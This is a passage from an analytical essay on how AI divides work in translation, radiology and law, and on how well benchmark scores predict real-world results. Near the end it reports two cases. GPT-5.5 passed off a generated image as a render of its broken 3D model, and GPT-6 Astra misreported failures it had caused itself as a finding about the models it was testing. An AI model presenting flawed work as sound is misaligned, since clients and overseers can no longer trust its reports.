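A simple comparison of places could mislead, because a city with many recent immigrants might both use Google Translate more and need more translators, which would hide any harm to employment. The underlying paper by Llanos-Paredes and Frey, which covers 695 local labour markets, therefore also uses an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people use Google Translate but should not affect translators' jobs in any other way. It also uses placebo tests, which look for effects where there should be none. The paper finds that better machine translation also reduced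 employers' demand for skills in Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German.

In an account of the research for Convoco, Frey and Llanos-Paredes estimate that there would have been about 28,000 more jobs for translators and interpreters between 2010 and 2023 without widespread machine translation, which does not mean that 28,000 people lost their jobs. The total is less certain than the direction of the effect because many translators work remotely, so people's use of Google Translate in one city may reduce work for translators in another.

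More recently, the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports a marked drop in the number of translators over five years. It also reports that their share of US employment is almost 20 percent below its peak, and that their typical pay is now consistently below that of the whole workforce. These figures show when the decline happened, but they do not separate the effect of AI from other causes, which is what Frey and Llanos-Paredes tried to do.

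Surveys of translators point in the same direction but are weaker evidence. Frey and Llanos-Paredes cite a 2024 survey in which more than 75 percent of translators feared that generative AI would reduce their incomes, which is a prediction, not a measure of pay. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (2026), Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025. Many said they had lost work and were doing more post-editing. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4 percent were considering it and 52.8 percent were not.

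Only 18 percent of the association's members started the survey, and those who had lost work may have been more likely to take part. The Canadian government's Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, has announced that it will cut its workforce by 25 percent by 2030.

The survey also suggests that newcomers may have more trouble learning the job. Of 48 translators in a position to supervise students, almost half had become less willing or unwilling to do so because of AI. Bowker and Rodrigues point out that trainees used to learn on straightforward texts, which AI increasingly translates.

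Post-editing has not replaced other translation work everywhere. In a 2025 British survey that Bowker and Rodrigues cite, it made up 23.5 percent of translators' work on average. Close to a fifth spent more than half their time on it, but almost two-thirds spent less than a quarter. ATC (2026), a British trade association, found that almost all translation companies use AI, but to widely varying extents.

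### The quality that buyers need

Companies split texts into sentences at a time when machines could not use context from other sentences. Many buyers accepted the result. Whether or not they thought sentences were independent, it was worth it to them as long as they saved more on the price than they lost in quality.

Whether a job is separable in practice depends on the quality the buyer needs as well as on the nature of the work. Suppose a good translation of the article about the app with three names costs $240 and a quick post-edit costs $120. An investor who wants to know what the company has launched should buy the post-edit, because the investor may lose only a few minutes working out that the three names refer to one product. The company itself should pay for the good translation, because it might otherwise have to reprint a $2,000 brochure. The sentences depend on each other equally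 in both cases, but the inconsistency is expensive only for the company.

Evidence from a large freelance marketplace fits this explanation. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet) ?* studied what happened after Google introduced neural translation for some languages. Translation jobs in those languages fell considerably, and standardised work fell more than creative work. This was before today's language models, so creative translators may have less protection now.

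Creative work still seems to be one of the stronger parts of the market. Bowker and Rodrigues report that the 2026 European Language Industry Survey found business growing in entertainment, arts and culture. Publishers also still pay people to translate novels, including all 15 in Ferstler and colleagues' experiment. But Veen Bosch & Keuning, the largest Dutch trade publisher, has announced AI-assisted translation, and the Japanese publisher Shogakukan has released an app with AI-assisted translations of light novels, which are short and illustrated. Amazon offers machine translation to self-published authors. Many of them could not have paid a translator, so some of this work adds translated books without replacing a translator.

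Law and medicine are the most common specialisms among translators in Belgium and Switzerland. A mistake in these fields can cost far more than the translation, which gives buyers a reason to pay for a specialist, though a lawyer's client could pay that specialist to post-edit a machine translation carefully instead of translating from scratch. In Quebec, translators asked about their specialism most often answered "generalist". Translators who do general work between English and French compete with machines that are good at both languages, and their buyers can often tolerate small faults. Human translators still have an advantage in languages like Maasai, which machines translate poorly.

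Buyers may also accept a bad translation because most of them cannot read one of the two languages and so cannot tell that it is bad. In one experiment from their 2020 article, Läubli and colleagues had two professional translators and three language-technology researchers rank human and machine translations of Chinese news. The professionals clearly preferred the human version, while the researchers' rankings showed no significant difference between it and the better machine translation. If even bilingual researchers miss such differences, a buyer who reads only English is likely to miss more. The growth of post-editing therefore shows that buyers will pay for it, but not that they always get the quality they need.

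Disappointed buyers could go back to human translators. Bowker and Rodrigues asked the Quebec translators whether clients had returned after a bad experience with AI. Their answers were mixed, and many did not know.

### What translators object to

Translators complain about the job of post-editing as well as the text. Many of the 79 Danish translators whom Flanagan and colleagues surveyed in 2023 worried that it would leave them with less creative satisfaction and control. In a 2022 French survey, 57 percent of translators refused post-editing work because they found it uninteresting or badly paid. In Britain, translators who did more post-editing were less likely to think their pay was fair.

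Mao and Zheng (2026), in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?*, surveyed 268 translators who used generative AI. Those who relied on it heavily tended to have a weaker professional identity, especially when they relied on it for work that demanded expertise. The survey took place at a single point in time, so translators who already felt less attached to the profession may have chosen to rely on AI more.

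The evidence on quality supports some of the translators' objections. Readers prefer human translations of novels, and dividing a text can make it inconsistent in ways that common scoring methods miss. But in the 2025 competition, human translations missed the top group for most language pairs, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that machines translate worse than people. Even where a machine's draft is good enough for the buyer, translators can reasonably object that correcting it is duller and pays less than translating.

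Most translators are willing to use machine translation. In a 2022 survey of 446 professionals by the researcher Michael Farrell, which Flanagan and colleagues describe, almost 70 percent used it. Fewer than a fifth of these users mainly did traditional post-editing. Most preferred to use the machine as a dictionary, for inspiration, or alongside their other software. Experienced translators were less likely to accept post-editing assignments but just as likely to use machine translation in their own work. Translators who choose how to use it can read the whole text first and settle on one name for the app before they start translating.

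## Radiology and law, where AI does part of the reading

A translation company usually has a machine do part of the work on every text. A hospital can use AI the same way on scans, having it mark suspicious spots or draft each report for a radiologist to correct. The hospital can also use AI to sort the scans, so that radiologists give some less attention than others, or none, and so far sorting has saved more work.

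Radiology became a standard example in arguments about AI and jobs because Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10 percent. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job postings, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay rose 9 percent in a year to $571,000 in 2025. Gans notes that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiologists' employment will grow by 5 percent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations.

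Hinton has since explained that he was speaking only about image analysis. He was partly right about that task, since AI now matches or beats most radiologists at recognising some conditions, but he was wrong to infer the future of the whole job from it.

### How much of the job is reading scans

Estimates of how much time radiologists spend reading images vary widely. Observers in Vancouver followed radiologists for 154 hours in 2012 and found they spent 36.4 percent of their time interpreting images (AuntMinnie's *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images*). In a study of pediatric radiologists that AuntMinnie also describes, the figure was 52 percent, and interruptions took up most of the rest. A review by Curtis Langlotz and colleagues at Stanford gives a figure of 66.7 percent, but that also includes time spent performing studies.

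Langlotz and colleagues used their figures to make the kind of forecast the task-based view recommends. Morton's *What effect will AI have on the radiologist workforce?* explains that they listed radiologists' tasks, estimated from published evidence how much AI would speed up each one, and added up the results. They concluded that AI would reduce the hours of radiologists' work needed by about 33 percent within five years, with a range of 14 to 49 percent. Most of the saving would come from AI drafting reports and removing normal scans from those radiologists have to read.

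They do not expect job losses, because they think growth in the number of scans will more than offset the reduction. That may be optimistic. If each scan takes a third less time, the number of scans has to rise by half to keep radiologists as busy as before. The number of cross-sectional scans, such as CT and MRI, nearly doubled in the past decade, or grew about 40 percent every five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads grew by only 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. But with so many posts unfilled, hospitals could need fewer hours from radiologists without dismissing anyone.

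Some of radiologists' tasks besides reading can also be separated without much difficulty. A practice in South Australia with more than 60 radiologists hired one assistant to take over some of their administrative work. In a year, the assistant saved them nearly 680 hours, or about 11 hours each (AuntMinnie's *Rad assistants can save practices hundreds of noninterpretive task hours*).

### An experiment with AI and patients' histories

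*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on dividing the work of reading scans. In it, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and at other times they also saw the AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had seen.

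A patient's history can change what an X-ray means. A cloudy area in the lung could be pus, fluid or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pneumonia is a likely explanation, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. When the history matters, a firm that gives AI only the image has split the task badly, because the AI lacks information it needs to interpret the image.

Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each answer with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI alone did better than 78 percent of the radiologists. When radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own moved 18 percent closer to the AI's but were no more accurate on average. The radiologists also took about 4 percent longer. Seeing the clinical history did improve accuracy, reducing the average distance from the specialists' opinion by 4 percent. The specialists had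 seen the history too, so the comparison may favour radiologists who had it.

The average effect of the AI was close to zero because it helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when the AI was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

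Suppose one patient in ten has a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 20 percent chance that this patient has it. The AI's estimate is 40 percent, based on the same shadow. If the radiologist has already taken everything about the shadow into account, the AI adds nothing and the estimate should stay at 20 percent. Treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence would raise it to 60 percent. Giving the AI's estimate a quarter of the weight of independent evidence would raise it to 28 percent, which is still too high. But if the AI has detected something the radiologist missed, that low weight discards most of the new information.

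Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should handle each case, given how confident the AI was. Where the AI's estimates helped radiologists, the AI still did better alone, and involving a radiologist cost about $10 in time. Where the AI was unsure, radiologists usually did better without seeing its estimate. So the best plan gave most cases to either the AI or a radiologist, and few to both. For cloudy areas in the lung, radiologists took part in about half the cases if a missed diagnosis was costly enough. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI decided nearly every case.

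This plan depends on mistakes that radiologists might learn to avoid. The AI alone does better than 78 percent of the radiologists, but someone who combined the two sources of evidence perfectly would do better than 86 percent. If radiologists could do that, many more cases would go to a person using AI. The experiment used an image classifier from 2019 and considered one condition at a time. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that AI could substitute for radiologists in diagnosing a particular case but complement them in the job as a whole.

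### Working from AI drafts

Newer systems write a draft of the whole report. In a 2025 study of everyday hospital practice, radiologists took an average of 160 seconds to document an X-ray when they had a draft and 189 seconds when they didn't, a 15.5 percent reduction (Physics World). Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports and found no difference in clinical accuracy, according to AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*. The researchers did not assign the drafts at random, so differences between the cases could explain part of the saving.

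A saving of about half a minute is useful, but much smaller than one might expect from a system that writes the entire report. The radiologist still has to look at the image to know whether the draft is right. Older tools that flag possible problems can even slow the work down, because radiologists have to work out which detections are false, Langlotz told Imaging Technology News (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026). In a 2025 census by Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, 75 percent of departments used AI. Departments credited report drafting with reducing workload more often than any other use, but only 24 percent did so (AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*).

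AI-drafted reports are also hard to test. A company can check a tool that looks for one condition by counting how often it is right. A draft report may mention any of thousands of findings, along with each one's location, severity and any change. In *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026), the head of one company says that testing every finding "would be infeasible". A Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten such models says they are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely.

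ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes a comparison in which 88.4 percent of AI-written reports were acceptable by the usual standard, about the same as for radiologists' reports. But the AI's reports were more likely to need some revision. They included more of the abnormalities that needed follow-up, but also more false alarms. Most of the chest radiologists surveyed did not think the AI's reports were reliable enough to replace their own.

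### Removing the second reader

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms needed two readers. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or the usual double reading. The AI scored each mammogram in the AI-supported group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI also helped with detection.

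In earlier results, radiologists using AI did 44 percent less screen reading and found 29 percent more cancers (ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026)). The final results, from January 2026, concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which the previous screening may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026)). Screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups, so false alarms were no more common with AI (epocrates).

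These rates amount to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, in groups of about 53,000. That difference could easily be due to chance, though AusDoc's headline says that AI cut interval cancers by 12 percent. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, and it did. That is enough to recommend AI-supported screening, since it also took much less work.

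MASAI does not show that AI can read mammograms alone, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The screening programme had already divided the work before it used AI, by having two people read each mammogram separately. Removing one of them did not require anyone to pass on what they had learned.

### Reporting normal X-rays without a radiologist

Some European hospitals can use AI to report certain scans without a radiologist. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in 2022 to do this for chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence. In September 2026, the company Vara received European certification to do the same for normal breast screens in 32 countries (Blake, 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*).

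Normal scans are unusually easy to separate from the rest of a radiologist's work, although it is difficult to know which scans are normal. If an X-ray is normal, the radiologist rarely needs to compare treatments, call a surgeon or recommend another scan. Nobody has to take over the case from the AI, so little context can be lost in a handover.

In a Danish study, ChestLink recognised 28 percent of the normal chest X-rays, or 7.8 percent of all X-rays in the study (AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*). In a larger British study, it recognised 26.5 percent of about 37,000 normal X-rays. It also classified as normal 426 X-rays that clinicians had reported as abnormal, though only 15 of these disagreements were clinically significant (AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*).

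Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, tested a different system at five British hospital sites for a year. In this silent trial, the AI assessed 63,083 X-rays without affecting anyone's care. It called 20 percent of them normal, and experts found 31 clinically significant misses among those. The paper reports this as a miss rate of 0.05 percent of all the X-rays, but for a hospital that planned to leave the "normal" ones unread, the more relevant rate is 31 out of 12,422, or one in 400. That could still be acceptable, since radiologists miss things too, but the trial compared the AI with radiologists' reports and did not measure how often the radiologists missed something.

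Removing a fifth of the scans also saves less than a fifth of the time if normal scans are quicker to read than abnormal ones. Suppose a radiologist has 50 normal X-rays that take a minute each and 50 abnormal ones that take three minutes each. If AI clears 20 of the normal ones, the total reading time falls by 10 percent, from 200 minutes to 180. The remaining scans are harder on average. Radiologists may also get less practice at recognising normal ones, much as the Polish colonoscopy doctors may have become less attentive.

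### Technology or rules?

In the United States, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let AI alone report a Medicare patient's X-ray would save the radiologist's time but lose the fee. Lawsuits are another deterrent. More than 38 percent of US radiologists have faced at least one malpractice suit, according to a survey cited in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026). As of June 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had not authorised any AI system that drafts full reports from images. Hospitals could use such systems only in approved research, with a radiologist reviewing each draft.

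*Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that rules like these explain why radiologists have kept their jobs. Its author picked ten AI radiology products at random and found that patients could not legally use any of them by themselves. Only one had its own billing code, and providers could bill for it only in combination with human work. A commenter objected that hospitals, not patients, would replace radiologists, and that the products may be restricted because they do not work well enough.

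The post also points out that because licensing limits the number of radiologists, a fall in demand might reduce their pay without reducing their number. But their pay has risen, and many positions are vacant. Licensing may explain why radiologists are scarce and why hospitals must use them, but the rise in pay also suggests that growing demand for scans has added more work than AI has saved.

European regulators let ChestLink report normal X-rays by itself, but in the Danish study this would have covered fewer than 8 percent of X-rays. For the rest, the limit was what the software could confidently recognise rather than the rules. The British census suggests that many departments also lack the staff and expertise to introduce AI effectively. American rules do not forbid autonomous diagnosis altogether. The FDA has cleared a few tools outside radiology to work without a physician reading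 the image, including IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease (Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*). Narrow tools with a clear result seem to have the best chance of approval.

Both the technology and the rules prevent AI from reporting on abnormal scans alone. Even if Medicare began paying for reports by AI alone, hospitals would still have to worry about wrong measurements and invented findings. For normal scans, the rules are a larger part of the reason, at least in the United States.

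### How lawyers gave away document review

Lawyers gave some of their reading to other people long before AI could do any of it. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to give the other every relevant document it holds, so someone has to go through huge numbers of emails to find them. From the early 2000s, American law firms and their clients sent much of this work to temporary lawyers and companies in India. In 2008 the American Bar Association advised that lawyers could outsource legal work if they supervised it and remained responsible for the result.

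Outsourcing is a useful test of whether document review can be separated from other legal work because people did the review both before and after, so the limits of AI did not affect the result. The reviewers followed written instructions about what counted as relevant, marked each document, and passed on the ones that mattered. They did not know the client or plan the case. A firm could check their work by having its own lawyers reread a sample.

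Document review was good enough for clients to keep buying it, but it was far from perfect. In 2010 Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot had two new teams review a sample of documents from an old case. Each team picked out only about half of the documents that the original reviewers had marked as relevant. Software agreed with the original reviewers about as often as the new teams did. The review could still be separated from the rest of the legal work even though the answers were not very consistent, perhaps because usually no single document decided the case. A reviewer who knew the case well might still have seen the importance of an email that looked harmless to an outsider.

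Software then took over part of the work that people had already separated. Lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the program learns to rank the rest. *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* (Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues, 2026) describes how similar tools learn to find types of clause in contracts. It points out that a professional can see what the tool selected, but not why, or what it nearly selected. Lawyers therefore need to check a sample of the rejected documents too.

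In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2017), Dana Remus and Frank Levy used billing records to see how lawyers spent their time. At large firms, document review took up about 4 percent of billed hours, while legal analysis and strategy took more than a quarter. They estimated that adopting all the new legal technology at once would reduce lawyers' hours by about 13 percent. Document review took so little time partly because firms had already outsourced or automated much of it. A list of what lawyers do today therefore leaves out the tasks that were easiest to hand to other people or machines.

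Their estimate also predates AI that can write. Faulconbridge and colleagues cite more recent estimates that about 40 percent of working time in professional services such as law could be automated. Like exposure scores, these estimates describe what AI might do, not how much work firms have handed over to it.

### AI on legal assignments

In the 2025 trial *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave law students six assignments, such as analysing a complaint and writing a persuasive letter. The students worked without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up documents and bases its answers on them. Both tools improved the quality of the work and, in five of the six assignments, raised productivity, a measure combining quality and speed. The significant productivity gains ranged from 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview and from 38 to 115 percent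 with Vincent.

The students who used o1-preview produced more analysis but also some invented material. Those who used Vincent, which looks up sources, produced about as much invented material as students working without AI. Looking up sources seems to reduce invented material, one of the main problems lawyers have with AI. The models have also improved a great deal since then.

The trial is good evidence that AI can help with a self-contained legal assignment. But it did not test whether legal tasks can be separated from one another, because the researchers supplied the problem and graded each piece of work on its own. No participant had to find out what a confused client wanted, or negotiate using a memo that AI had helped to write.

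*JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding more directly, though with 16 people in China who had no legal training. They read court judgments either as ordinary documents or with an AI system that mapped the case and linked each explanation to the original passage. With the system, people finished faster and felt that they understood the decision better, but their scores on a comprehension test were not reliably different.

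Chen and colleagues also let participants use a chatbot while reading a court judgment. The chatbot helped once participants had a question, but they still had to think of the question, fit the answers together and check them against the text. Lawyers would also have to do this work, though they would find it easier.

### What professional firms have handed over

Solon and McBurney, researchers at King's College London, interviewed senior managers and partners at 11 professional service firms, from small practices to global ones. Many described a similar division of work, a "20-60-20 rule" in which people do the first 20 percent of a task, AI does the middle 60 percent, and people do the last 20 percent. People start by framing the problem, which includes writing and ordering the prompts, and finish by judging the output.

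If a memo takes ten hours, the rule suggests that AI could save six. But the last part, judging the memo, may take longer for someone who did not write it. If it takes four hours instead of two, AI saves only four hours. The interviews do not show how much time firms save, because the rule is based on managers' descriptions and not on measurements.

The interviewees said people are needed at the start and end of the work because AI makes things up and lacks context. Both reasons could become less important, since the firms already get much better drafts when they write longer prompts and give the model access to their own documents.

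In many firms, the 20-60-20 rule resembles the way partners worked before AI. A partner decided what the client needed, a junior did the research and wrote a draft, and the partner corrected it. The middle of the task could be easy to give to AI because partners already knew how to delegate it. Solon and McBurney report that senior partners now use AI for tasks that juniors used to do, which is making firms flatter and entry into the profession harder.

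### What the separable tasks had in common

The successful cases in radiology, law and translation have some features in common:

| Task | Is the input standard? | How can someone check the result? | What does the next person need to know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reading of a low-risk mammogram | Yes | Count the cancers that appear later | Usually nothing |
| Reporting a normal chest X-ray | Mostly | Compare with radiologists' reports | Usually nothing |
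| Reviewing documents for a lawsuit | No, but written instructions define relevance | Reread a sample | Which documents are relevant |
| Translating a sentence | Yes, if software splits the text | Compare with the original | Names and tone used elsewhere |
| Drafting a report on an abnormal scan | Yes | Read the scan again | What the finding means for this patient |
| Advising a client | No | Wait, sometimes for years | Most of what the lawyer has learned |

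A standard input makes a task easier to separate from the rest of the job, but it is neither sufficient nor always necessary. Reports on normal and abnormal chests start from the same kind of X-ray, but reports on abnormal chests are much harder to separate. Firms have outsourced email review for two decades, even though emails come in every form.

Being able to measure the error rate over many similar cases seems to matter more. The mammography researchers could count the cancers afterwards and decide whether the whole arrangement was safe, without checking each of the AI's decisions as it made them. A lawyer who advises a client on an unusual merger has no comparable set of cases from which to measure an error rate.

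People had also divided several of these tasks before AI arrived. Radiology in Sweden used a second reader, law firms sent work to outside reviewers and junior lawyers, and translation software split texts into sentences. In each case, somebody had already worked out what to hand over and what to expect back. Camille and the other Sciences Po students had to work that out for themselves.

RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, has publicised a proposal for arranging radiology along these lines. AI could prepare background on the patient before the radiologist reads the scan, write the report afterwards, or handle some cases entirely while radiologists take the others. Only the last option avoids a hand-off between AI and radiologist within a case, but it requires a reliable way to identify simple cases. If a difficult case is wrongly classed as simple, no radiologist looks at the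 scan.

### Do professionals exaggerate how indivisible their work is?

Professionals have a financial reason to say that their work can't be divided into tasks. If clients and legislators believe this, clients keep paying high fees and the law keeps requiring a licensed person. Faulconbridge and colleagues explain that professionals demonstrate expertise and mark the boundaries of their profession by mastering certain tasks, so they may defend those tasks to protect their identity as well as their income.

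The King's College interviews may reflect self-interest, because the people who said human judgement was essential were senior managers and partners whose firms sell that judgement. Some of them argued that if judgement were unnecessary, software companies would already have made their firms obsolete. But an established way of working can take a long time to replace, as happened with AT&T's telephone operators, and licensing and clients' habits can add to the delay. Companies that sell AI have the opposite interest, so their accounts need the same caution.

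Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist quoted by Willison, gives a more charitable explanation. He says most people would deny that their own job could be split into well-defined tasks and automated one task at a time, but find this plausible for other people's jobs because they know those jobs less well. In 2025 he wrote that, as far as he could tell, no one had identified a task at which human radiologists beat AI, and suggested that the task model might therefore be incomplete. His premise is too strong, since Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did better than the AI in their study when the AI's predictions were uncertain. But he is right that familiarity affects how divisible a job seems, and professionals could be both biased and better informed about their own work.

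Professionals' actions are better evidence than their statements of whether they think their work can be divided. Lawyers sent document review to India when it saved money, and partners are now giving AI the work of juniors. Radiologists have adopted AI widely. A profession that treated all its work as indivisible would be unlikely to do this. Senior professionals seem willing to hand over tasks when they keep the savings and the final decision. A claim that work cannot be divided deserves the most suspicion when dividing it would cost the speaker money, as it can for a lawyer who bills by the hour.

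Radiologists say that they need to know the patient and not just the image, but they could be protecting their position. Agarwal and colleagues tested the claim in an experiment, which avoids relying on the radiologists' word. The patient's history helped only a little, and a future AI could read it too.

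## Whether task scores predict results on whole projects, employment and pay

Forecasts based on task scores assume that AI that does well on single tasks will also do well on whole projects, and that jobs and pay will change as a result. Researchers have tested AI on paid commissions and on one organisation's work. They have also compared exposure scores with what happened to employment and wages.

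### Single tasks, commissions and an organisation's own work

GDPval is a test made up of 1,320 tasks that professionals devised, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Patwardhan and colleagues took their figures on checking time from it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, explain that each task comes with only the information it requires. Experts compare the AI's output with a professional's and pick the better one or call a tie. In February 2026 the highest-scoring model, GPT-5.2 Pro, won or tied in 74 percent of comparisons.

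The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients on Upwork, such as animating an advertisement, drawing a floor plan and arranging a song. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects took freelancers an average of 29 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633 (median $200). Three people compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the test, the best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent in mid-2026.

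Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests AI on work its own staff do regularly. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch grades the results against the requirements an employee would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models in October 2026 met 65 percent of these requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put the newer Claude Fable 5.2 at 82 percent in November, but none of the six models in that round met the full standard on any task.

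| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the work comes from | Professionals devised it | Freelancers had sold it to clients | Epoch's staff do it regularly |
| What AI receives | The information it needs | The client's brief and files | A task for which it must gather context |
| What the score counts | Outputs at least as good as a professional's | Projects a client would accept | Share of requirements met |
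| Best score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (mid-2026) | 82% (November 2026) |

Epoch's score looks much better than the Remote Labor Index's partly because Epoch gives partial credit for meeting some of the requirements. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports scores with and without partial credit for the same 122 professional tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4 percent with partial credit but fully completed only 45.9 percent of the tasks. The difference can be even larger on long projects. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a test in which AI has to work from thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3 percent of tasks.

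Suppose a report has to meet 20 requirements, and AI meets each one 90 percent of the time. If its mistakes are unrelated, it meets all 20 only 12 percent of the time. Kremer's formula uses the same arithmetic, but missing one requirement rarely makes a report worthless. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would reject or revise every piece of work in its October round. If an employee can revise a day's work in an hour, the AI has still saved most of the day.

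### Why AI does worse on commissions

The gap between AI's scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can't show how much worse AI does when tasks must be combined, because the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index consists mostly of work such as images, video and 3D models, which AI has done less well. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, 45.6 percent of failed projects were of poor quality, 35.7 percent were incomplete, and 17.6 percent had technical problems such as corrupt files. (Some failed in more than one way.) If AI could do the parts of a project but not fit them together, one would expect inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changes from one view to the next, but these were the least common problem, at 14.8 percent of failed projects.

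The length of the commissions does not explain the low scores either. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the human completion time increased. If every extra hour of work were another chance to ruin the project, they would have fallen sharply. The finding doesn't refute the idea that errors multiply, because the hours a person needs may have little to do with the number of things AI can get wrong. Current models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but fail at transcribing music, which can be quick for a skilled professional.

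One of the projects shows how grading the parts separately can mislead. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was malformed. Someone who saw only the picture might have accepted it.

An AI judge is likely to miss this too, because it would have to open the model in the right software and inspect it. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge and adjusted it to match people's ratings of earlier AI models. The adjusted judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25 percent.

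Task scores may not even predict scores on similar tasks. Mercor, a company that makes AI tests, has extended GDPval with tasks that are not in the public set. Five models scored 79 to 86 percent on the public tasks but 58 to 65 percent on Mercor's. Claude Fable 5 scored lowest of the five on the public tasks and highest on Mercor's. Mercor's tasks may be harder, or developers may have tuned their models to the public ones.

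### How fast the scores are rising

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in less than a year. Another such rise would take it to 100 percent, but the remaining projects may be harder than those AI has already managed. Part of the increase came from more favourable test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that AI agents in the first round had one hour and little of the relevant software. The newest models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised their work until they improved it.

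Under these conditions, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If every attempt cost that much, clients would pay about $950 for each acceptable result, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer, and would also have to work out which results were acceptable. The actual cost was lower because most attempts did not reach the limit, and clients could save more by using AI only for the kinds of project it does well.

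The best average score on Epoch's test rose from 65 to 82 percent in less than a month. Anthropic's models accounted for all of the gain, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, the same as GPT-6 Astra in October. Epoch also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on its first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, so the step was evidently separable enough to hand over to AI. However, dropping it also makes the test harder. If an organisation removes tasks once AI can do them, the finding that AI fails every remaining task is less surprising.

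Most of the failures that Hong and colleagues describe involved judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. The AI did both tasks, but its mistake in setting up the experiment spoiled its interpretation of the results. In November, according to Hong, models still tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

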